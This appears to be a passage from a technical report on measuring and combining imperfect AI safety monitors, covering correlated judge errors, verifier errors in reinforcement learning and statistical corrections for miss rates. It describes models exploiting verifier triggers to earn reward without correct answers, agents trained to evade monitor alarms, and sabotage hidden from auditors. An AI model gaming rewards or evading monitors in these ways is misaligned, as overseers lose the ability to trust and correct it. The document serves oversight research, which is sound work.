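or 6.4%. A command that got past one check is probably a hard one, so the next check misses it about 66% of the time instead of 9.8%. Even ten such checks would miss 1.1% of dangerous commands together, slightly more than multiplication promises from two.

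Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a distribution in which nearly all inputs are easy and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed variation in difficulty, a majority vote would need 17 programs to fail that rarely. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

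Adding programs to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. A gate that blocks a command whenever any check flags it avoids this problem, because an extra check can only reduce the gate's misses, but the gate also blocks commands on every check's false alarms.

The calculation changes if the two checks find different commands hard, because their joint miss rate is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. With the same numbers, if the 10% of commands that are hard for one check are all easy for the other, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.4%, which is lower than it would be for independent checks. This is the statistical reason for combining different kinds of check, and it may explain why Yang's rules added more than a second judge did. Combining checks that read only a command's text will probably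 not help with `make clean`, because they will all struggle with a command whose effect depends on instructions stored elsewhere.

Shared difficulty may explain only part of the judges' overlap. Yang estimated that it accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted referrals, and concluded that the data could not determine the share. The checks need more information if commands are hard because information is missing, but a different kind of check would help more if the judges make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text.

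### Agreement is weak evidence of safety

Some systems ask a human to step in only when two classifiers disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined this design for alerts about attacks on computer networks, which the classifiers sorted into four levels of severity. One classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote of many decision trees. The other compared each record with the five most similar past records. The classifiers worked differently, but they learned from the same data and the same 30 features.

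On 82,332 test records, one classifier was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many.

When the two classifiers disagreed, the system used the more severe label. The classifiers had agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system still underestimated the danger, so a human who saw only disagreements would never have reviewed those cases. This share is high partly because the rule had already removed most of the underestimates that came from disagreement. The published figures imply that it would have been about 41% without the rule.

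McDonnell and colleagues also compared two versions of the random forest. The larger one was slightly more accurate, at 80.7% against 80.3%, but it disagreed with the other classifier less often. Disagreement triggered the safeguard, so the safeguard was triggered less often, and the system's rate of underestimates rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. The two versions also used different input features, so the forest's size may not be the only cause.

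### Errors that language models share

Studies of language models on other tasks find the same kind of overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges:

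$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

This number describes how much averaging the votes reduces random variation, so it can't be substituted for Yang's layers, which concern cases that every check misses. Some of the 51 items may also have had wrong reference labels, which would cause nine correct judges to all be scored as wrong.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority answer was correct on 84.3%, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

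Models from different companies also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, and two related Llama models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors.

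Better models can still make a safer pair even when their errors overlap more. If two judges each miss 10% of dangerous commands and one misses half of what the other misses, both miss 5% of the commands. If better judges each miss 2% and the overlap rises to 80%, both miss 1.6%. The second judge then catches only a fifth of what the first misses, down from half.

### When a monitor shares the agent's mistakes

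A monitor can also share errors with the agent it checks. Many dangerous actions begin with a misunderstanding, such as an agent taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared work. A monitor that misreads the request in the same way will approve the action.

The earlier example shows how much correlated errors could matter. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of requests with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.02, and a monitor has the same error rates on the same requests. Each misreads 9.8% of all requests. But the monitor judges only what the agent proposes, and it would approve about 66% of the agent's misreadings. Testing the monitor on a random sample of requests would greatly overestimate how much it protects against the agent's errors.

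Evidence on monitors and agents from the same model family is mostly indirect. Yang reports that Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. Since related models tend to share errors, an agent's close relative is probably a poor choice of monitor. The agreement between unrelated models suggests that using a monitor from another company may not help much either. Yang's own test could not measure the size of this family effect for gates, because its actions were test cases rather than a particular agent's mistakes. A direct test would have several agents propose actions and compare each monitor's miss rate on its own family's mistakes with its miss rate on other families' mistakes.

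Researchers have found that models can sometimes deliberately evade monitoring, in which case the monitor's misses would depend on what the agent was trying to do.

### Training on an imperfect verdict

Developers also use classifiers' verdicts to train models, so a classifier's errors can change the behaviour it judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model generates several answers to a problem, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The verifier may compare the answer with a known solution, run tests on code or use another language model to judge the answer. Training then makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A wrong verdict in training can therefore affect many later answers, rather than the single command it would affect at a gate.

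Let the reward $r$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The verifier now looks for the class "correct", so its false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its miss rate $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. A correct answer gets an average reward of $1-m$ and a wrong one gets $a$. The verifier's errors therefore again attenuate the signal, here the one the model learns from, by reducing the difference between these rewards from 1 to $1-a-m$.

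Rad, Filom and colleagues studied when such errors slow learning and when they reverse it in *Rate or Fate?*. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the answer depends on the sign of $1-a-m$. If it is positive, the model still improves, but more slowly. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

If $a$ and $m$ are known, a developer can correct the reward:

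$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-m}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of $a = 0.1$ and rejects correct ones at a rate of $m = 0.2$. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for correct answers and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) had already used confusion matrices to correct rewards in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models.

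El Mansouri and colleagues found that GRPO, a widely used training method, cancels their correction for reward errors. For each group of answers to the same problem, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The correction multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, which multiplies the standard deviation equally, so the factor cancels out in the division. The researchers therefore estimate what the standard deviation would have been with true rewards, and divide by that instead.

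In one test on school mathematics problems, a small model reached 76.5% accuracy without correction, 72.8% with the reward correction alone, and 79.1% with both changes. The researchers take the 72.8% result as evidence that both changes are necessary, but by their own argument the reward correction alone should have had no effect. The 3.7-point drop may therefore reflect ordinary variation between training runs, and it is larger than the 2.7-point gain from the full method.

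Among the tests that used real verifiers instead of simulated errors, the largest gain came with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, and the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. In this variant, the correction multiplies every difference in reward by $1/(1-a-m)$, about 1.7 here. This strengthens the reward relative to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but it does not help the verifier recognise wrong answers.

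### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The correction treats $a$ as the same for every wrong answer. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts all correct answers plus any answer containing a certain phrase, and that 5% of wrong answers contain it. Then $a$ is 0.05 and $m$ is 0. After correction, an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns about −0.05, so wrong answers earn zero on average. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, the same as a correct answer.

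Training acts on individual answers, so it makes the phrase more common. The false-alarm rate then rises, and the original correction is out of date. Measuring $a$ again does not help, because the corrected reward still cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that contain the phrase. Once every answer contains it, all answers earn the same reward, and no correction to that reward can distinguish between them. As with differential error, the error rate alone is not enough to predict the effect.

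El Mansouri and colleagues' method of measuring $a$ could easily miss such a phrase. They made wrong answers by changing the numbers in correct ones, so the sample did not include the mistakes that the model would learn to make. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction failed when the wrong verdicts followed the model's own common mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

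In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems and trained small language models on its verdicts. With no added errors, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Added error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
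| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy stayed fairly high. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote something like computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and training reinforced this. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers usually disappeared over time.

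The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number, its false-alarm rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Allowing errors in only one direction halved the range of accepted answers and reduced the verifier's initial mistakes, but the final results were worse, possibly because training pushed the model towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

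Wrongly rejecting answers did much less damage than wrongly accepting them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can avoid a format that the verifier wrongly rejects and still earn rewards only for correct answers, but if the verifier wrongly accepts a format, the model can use it to earn rewards without answering correctly.

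These experiments used errors that the researchers had planted, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real verifiers. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers just because they began with words that introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tricks that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

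Wrongly accepted answers do not always lead to collapse. Incomplete software tests raised one model's training score by about eight points without changing its accuracy on new problems, because the model did not learn to produce more of the faulty programs that the tests accepted. Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. One Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with a verifier that reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with no reversals. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. None trained agents that carry out long tasks with tools, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

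The analogy suggests a risk in training an agent to avoid a monitor's alarms and then using the same monitor as a gate. Suppose the untrained agent would propose 1,000 dangerous actions and the monitor would catch 900. If training removes 95% of those it would catch and changes nothing else, 45 remain, along with the 100 it misses. The monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 69%, although the same number of dangerous actions get through. If the agent also learns to replace some of the actions that raise alarms with dangerous ones that do not, more will get through. In both cases, the monitor's miss rate on the original test set would stay at 10%.

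### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

A developer may not notice from the rewards that a model is giving fewer correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 70% but 30% of those are wrong, the reward rises from 60% to 70% while the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls to 49%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the general condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Correctness falls when the loss from a growing share of accepted answers being wrong outweighs the gain from accepting more answers.

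They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a case where every accepted answer is correct and a case where some are wrong, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so no program that relies only on that record can tell the cases apart. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help. The proof assumes no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, but a person reading the log would have such knowledge and could recognize that empty answers are wrong.

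Moya and colleagues therefore check whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct and use these audits to steer training away from accepted errors. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was enough when the errors had only stopped accuracy from improving, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside its correct answers. Both remedies depend on correct audit labels or verdicts.

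## Estimating a monitor's true error rate from imperfect labels

A company can easily count how many actions its monitor flags. It is harder to find out how many actions were dangerous and how many of those the monitor missed, because someone has to check the actions, and checkers make mistakes.

### From a flag rate to a true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses sensitivity, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and specificity, the share of safe actions that it does not flag. With miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $a$, sensitivity is $1-m$ and specificity is $1-a$. If $b$ is the base rate, the flag rate $F$ is

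$$F = b(1-m) + (1-b)a = a + b(1-a-m)$$

Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$b = \frac{F-a}{1-a-m} = \frac{F + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur even if every action were safe. Dividing by the denominator then undoes the shrinkage that the monitor's errors cause, as in the reward correction for an imperfect verifier.

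In the earlier example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flagged about 108.9 of 10,000 actions, or 1.089%. The estimator gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true base rate. If the auditor wrongly took the specificity to be 98.5%, the estimate would be −0.46%, which is impossible. An assumed specificity of 99.5% would give 0.66%, more than six times too high. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only to 0.11%.

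*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users saw. If 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

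The correction works better when the outcome is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

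One way around the problem is to apply the correction only where true cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, applied it only to reports that an initial screen had selected, 78% of which were true cases. The corrected count therefore omits any true cases the screen missed.

### Adjusting by the average error

Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the flag rate for all actions and subtracts the monitor's average error in a labelled sample:

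$$\hat b = F - (F_L - b_L)$$

Here $F_L$ is the flag rate in the labelled sample, and $b_L$ is the share of that sample that is truly dangerous. In the example, the monitor flags 98.9 more actions per 10,000 than are dangerous, so the estimate is 1.089% − 0.989% = 0.1%. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the labelled sample and adds only part of the information from the flags:

$$\hat b = b_L + \lambda(F - F_L)$$

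The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. If flags are only weakly related to danger, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the result is nearly the same as a simple count of the labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, when the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases of interest and the samples are large, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has a lower variance still. They then used language models to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. Each pair of chatbots had 414 to 494 comparisons, and human votes on a random tenth of them served as labels. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to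 44 for untuned prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use.

Their variance formulas also show how much a monitor's flags help when danger is rare. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the 0.1% base rate to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor labels a random sample of actions and has an unlimited supply of unlabelled ones.

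| Method | Labelled actions needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | About 190,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | About 150,000 |
| Counting dangerous actions in the sample, ignoring the monitor | About 15,000 |
| PPI++ | About 14,000 |

Rogan-Gladen and the untuned method do worse than ignoring the monitor because they have to estimate the number of false alarms, which is about a hundred times the number of misses. PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by only about 7%, because only 8% of flags are correct.

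Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats labelling alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, the correction doesn't help at any base rate unless the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. Even if the judge is right 99% of the time, the correction helps only when the base rate is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for the correction to help, although one was on an easier benchmark.

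### When the labelled cases differ from deployment

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for a different reason. In their simulations, it was the only estimator that stayed unbiased as the calibration set's base rate changed. This matters because auditors often calibrate a monitor on a test set where danger is far more common than in deployment. Suppose half of the labelled actions are dangerous and the monitor's error rates are unchanged. The monitor flags 45.5% of that set, 4.5 percentage points less than the share that is dangerous. Untuned prediction-powered inference adds those 4.5 points to the deployment flag rate and estimates a base rate of 5.6%, which is 56 times too high. Rogan-Gladen still gives the correct 0.1%, because it takes only the two error rates from the labelled set.

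This advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and auto mode's very different miss rates on clear and ambiguous cases show that they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when an analyst measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them for two models. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with $1-a-m$ equal to 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

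| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate worse and indicated the wrong direction with high confidence. Dividing by a small $1-a-m$ magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but its interval still excluded the true value of 4.8. A company that calibrates a monitor on one coding agent and then switches to another takes the same risk.

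The safest design is therefore a random sample of labels from the deployment, which satisfies the assumptions of every method here. Calibrating on a separate set makes sense when the base rate has changed but there is good reason to think the kinds of case have not.

### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) audited the automated checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The test conversations had five to nine customer turns, in English or Mandarin. A language-model judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate gate determined the official result. Reviewers then read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool use.

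In a batch of 31 conversations, the automated checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Across several batches, the researchers put the share caught at about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The paper attributes both results to the gate, but the 31 conversations appear to be part of the 100, so the two catches probably came from the judge's log of low scores.

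The judge had often flagged the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

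Connecting the judge to the gate would be an obvious improvement, but it might stop many good conversations. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. Many of the notes may therefore have been false alarms, but nobody measured the judge's specificity.

No statistical correction can recover the 23 defects from the gate's record. The gate flagged nothing, so the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is minus the false-alarm rate, and the estimate is zero or negative. If the gate can never flag a quality defect, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. Using the 20% sensitivity from other batches would not help either. A gate that independently caught each defect with a probability of 20% would miss all 23 only about 0.6% of the time, so that figure evidently did not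 apply to this batch.

If such a gate flags something, the correction to its flag rate is large and very uncertain. For a flag rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true defect rate of 29% to 56%. They treat this as an illustration because their sensitivity is the share of recurring problems caught, while the formula needs the share of faulty conversations caught. The test conversations also contained more difficult cases than real traffic would, and the count of 23 comes from a single analyst. These weaknesses affect the exact figures, but a gate that flags nothing is still just as uninformative.

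### Checking mainly what the monitor caught

Most companies find out whether a monitor was right in only some cases, because people tend to review blocked actions and rarely look at allowed ones. Medical researchers call this partial verification. They face the same problem because doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive.

Suppose a gate handles a million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, and an auditor checks every blocked action but only one in 100 allowed actions. If the gate misses 10% of the dangerous actions, the auditor finds the 900 it blocked and, on average, one of the 100 it allowed, so the miss rate appears to be about 0.1%. If the gate misses half, the auditor finds the 500 it blocked and, on average, five of the 500 it allowed, so the miss rate appears to be only about 1%.

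If the auditor chose the allowed actions at random, each one should count as 100. This gives the correct miss rates, 10% and 50%. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) distinguishes cases where the decision to check depends only on recorded information from cases where it also depends on the unknown truth. Weighting works only in the first case. For example, if people check an allowed action only after noticing missing files, no known weight can account for a stolen password that nobody noticed. Auto mode's 52-case test set has this limitation.

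Blocked actions never run, so the auditor has to judge what they would have done. Running them in a sealed container, as Caper does, can show their effects but not whether the user wanted them.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), a study of algorithms that read health records, recommends choosing which cases to check by a known random procedure. Some cases can have a higher chance of selection than others. Pinterest, for example, samples content in proportion to its number of views and a model's risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. A small constant in the sampling formula keeps every item's probability above zero. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends a form of prediction-powered inference to samples like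 this. With large samples, its confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the model is, as long as the analyst knows the selection probabilities.

Sampling by risk score helps most with missed actions that scored close to the blocking threshold. It still takes many labels to find dangerous actions that the monitor scored as clearly safe. In the example, suppose 60 of the 100 missed actions are among the 10,000 allowed actions with the most suspicious scores, and the other 40 are among the remaining 979,000. An auditor who checks 5,000 from each group will find about 30 of the 60. But about four times in five, the auditor will find none of the 40 and estimate that the gate missed only about 60 actions in total. In most of the remaining audits, the auditor will find one of the 40, which counts as about 196 missed actions when scaled up to the whole group, and the estimate will be about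 256.

### How many dangerous cases an audit needs

If a monitor misses a share $m$ of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches all $n$ dangerous cases in a test is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible makes this chance 5%, which gives the limit used earlier for tests without a failure:

$$m \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous cases with no misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 300,000 actions to include that many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. It calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes more than 2,995 prompts without a failure, while the largest test set it reviewed had 2,100.

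The number $n$ must be a count of dangerous cases. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen allowed actions and finds nothing wrong. The share of allowed actions that are dangerous could still be 0.1%, or about ten in every 10,000 actions. If the gate catches nine dangerous actions in every 10,000, it could be missing more than half of them.

Measuring an imperfect monitor's sensitivity also takes a large sample. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 confirmed violations are enough to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, but finding 100 is the main obstacle when violations are rare. Testers can write synthetic cases instead, but the error bound then applies only to violations like the ones they thought of.

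### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the labellers' judgements are correct. If danger is rare, even very good labels can badly distort a miss rate. In the 10,000-action example, suppose the labellers recognise all ten dangerous actions but also mislabel one in 1,000 safe actions as dangerous. They count about 20 dangerous actions. The monitor flagged nine of the ten that are truly dangerous and, if its errors are unrelated to the labellers', almost none of the mislabelled safe ones, so its miss rate appears to be about 55% instead of 10%.

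Mistakes that the labeller shares with the monitor make the monitor's miss rate look lower than it is. If the monitor's only miss comes from misreading a user's request, and the labeller misreads it the same way, the labeller marks the action "safe" and the apparent miss rate is zero. Showing labellers the monitor's verdict makes shared mistakes more likely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards that verdict.

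Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. The two agreed on 72. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both identified. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. If they missed defects independently, about 15 × 9/8, or 17, conversations had defects. If some defects were hard for both to see, the total was higher.

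Human labels can be much less reliable when someone has tried to hide the problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors read records of research tasks and estimated the probability of sabotage. Counting an estimate of at least 50% as a flag, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged tasks and 17 of the 49 honest ones. If 1% of tasks were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of the flags would be correct. Labels like these could not serve as ground truth for testing a sabotage monitor.

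### Combining several imperfect labellers

With enough labellers, one can estimate each labeller's error rates without treating any of them as correct. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 model assumes that the labellers' verdicts are independent given the true class. Three labellers who each say "safe" or "dangerous" can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each labeller. Two labellers give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three labellers.

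The calculation uses how strongly the labellers agree. If $c_{12}$ is the covariance between the verdicts of labellers 1 and 2, and $J_1$ is labeller 1's value of $1-a-m$, independence implies

$$c_{12} = b(1-b)J_1J_2 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad b(1-b)J_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

The analyst can then use how often all three agree to estimate $b$ and $J_1$ separately. They must also assume that at least one labeller is better than chance, because the data would fit equally well if "safe" and "dangerous" were swapped and every labeller were usually wrong.

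Shared errors can make these estimates misleading. Suppose two related language models and a person label the same actions, half of which are dangerous, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the covariance between any two labellers is 0.16. If the two models share enough errors to raise the covariance between them to 0.20, the method estimates that each model is wrong about 5% of the time and the person about 14%. The person appears less accurate because they don't share the models' mistakes.

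*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes the independence assumption by requiring it only among cases that have the same true class and similar recorded features, such as the length, style and difficulty of a text. Labellers may then share errors caused by those features, but the method still fails if their errors have a common cause that the analyst has not recorded, such as similar training data. Egami and Shin recommend using different families of models and varying the prompts. Adding a fourth labeller also allows a partial test of the assumption, because it gives 15 frequencies from which to estimate nine unknowns. Evidence that even unrelated models often give the same wrong answer suggests that auditors should also keep some carefully checked labels.

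### Alarm thresholds with a bounded error rate

Auditors can also use labelled cases to set a monitor's threshold so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit. Schirmer and colleagues do this for their monitor, which raises an alarm when an output's estimated safety drops too low. To limit missed detections, the developer collects $n$ outputs known to be unsafe and counts the number $k$ that a given threshold would miss. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold for which

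$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable miss rate. This is the conformal rule from the sidewalk example, applied to unsafe outputs alone. With 99 unsafe examples and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss nine.

This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 99 cases, the monitor's true miss rate would exceed 10% for almost half of those sets. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter rule that keeps the miss rate below the limit with a chosen probability. With the same 99 cases and a probability of 95%, their formula allows only three misses. Meeting the 10% limit with that probability requires at least 29 unsafe examples, consistent with the $3/n$ rule.

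They tested the limit on missed detections with solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong. The measured miss rate stayed within the limit, but low limits caused many false alarms because the guarantee cannot improve the underlying score. When they limited false alarms instead, in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that some limits are impossible to meet. If a monitor gives its highest danger score to 2% of harmless cases, any threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 2%.

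The guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct and that the calibration cases come from the same source as those in deployment. The limit on missed detections still holds if danger becomes rarer or more common, because it is calculated only from unsafe cases, but not if the kind of danger changes. For example, a threshold set on obviously destructive commands gives no guarantee for commands where the user's consent is unclear. As with conformal sets, the limit applies only to the average miss rate, so the monitor could still miss every example of a rare kind of danger. A developer who trains an agent to avoid the monitor's alarms would need new labelled cases from that agent to recalibrate the threshold.
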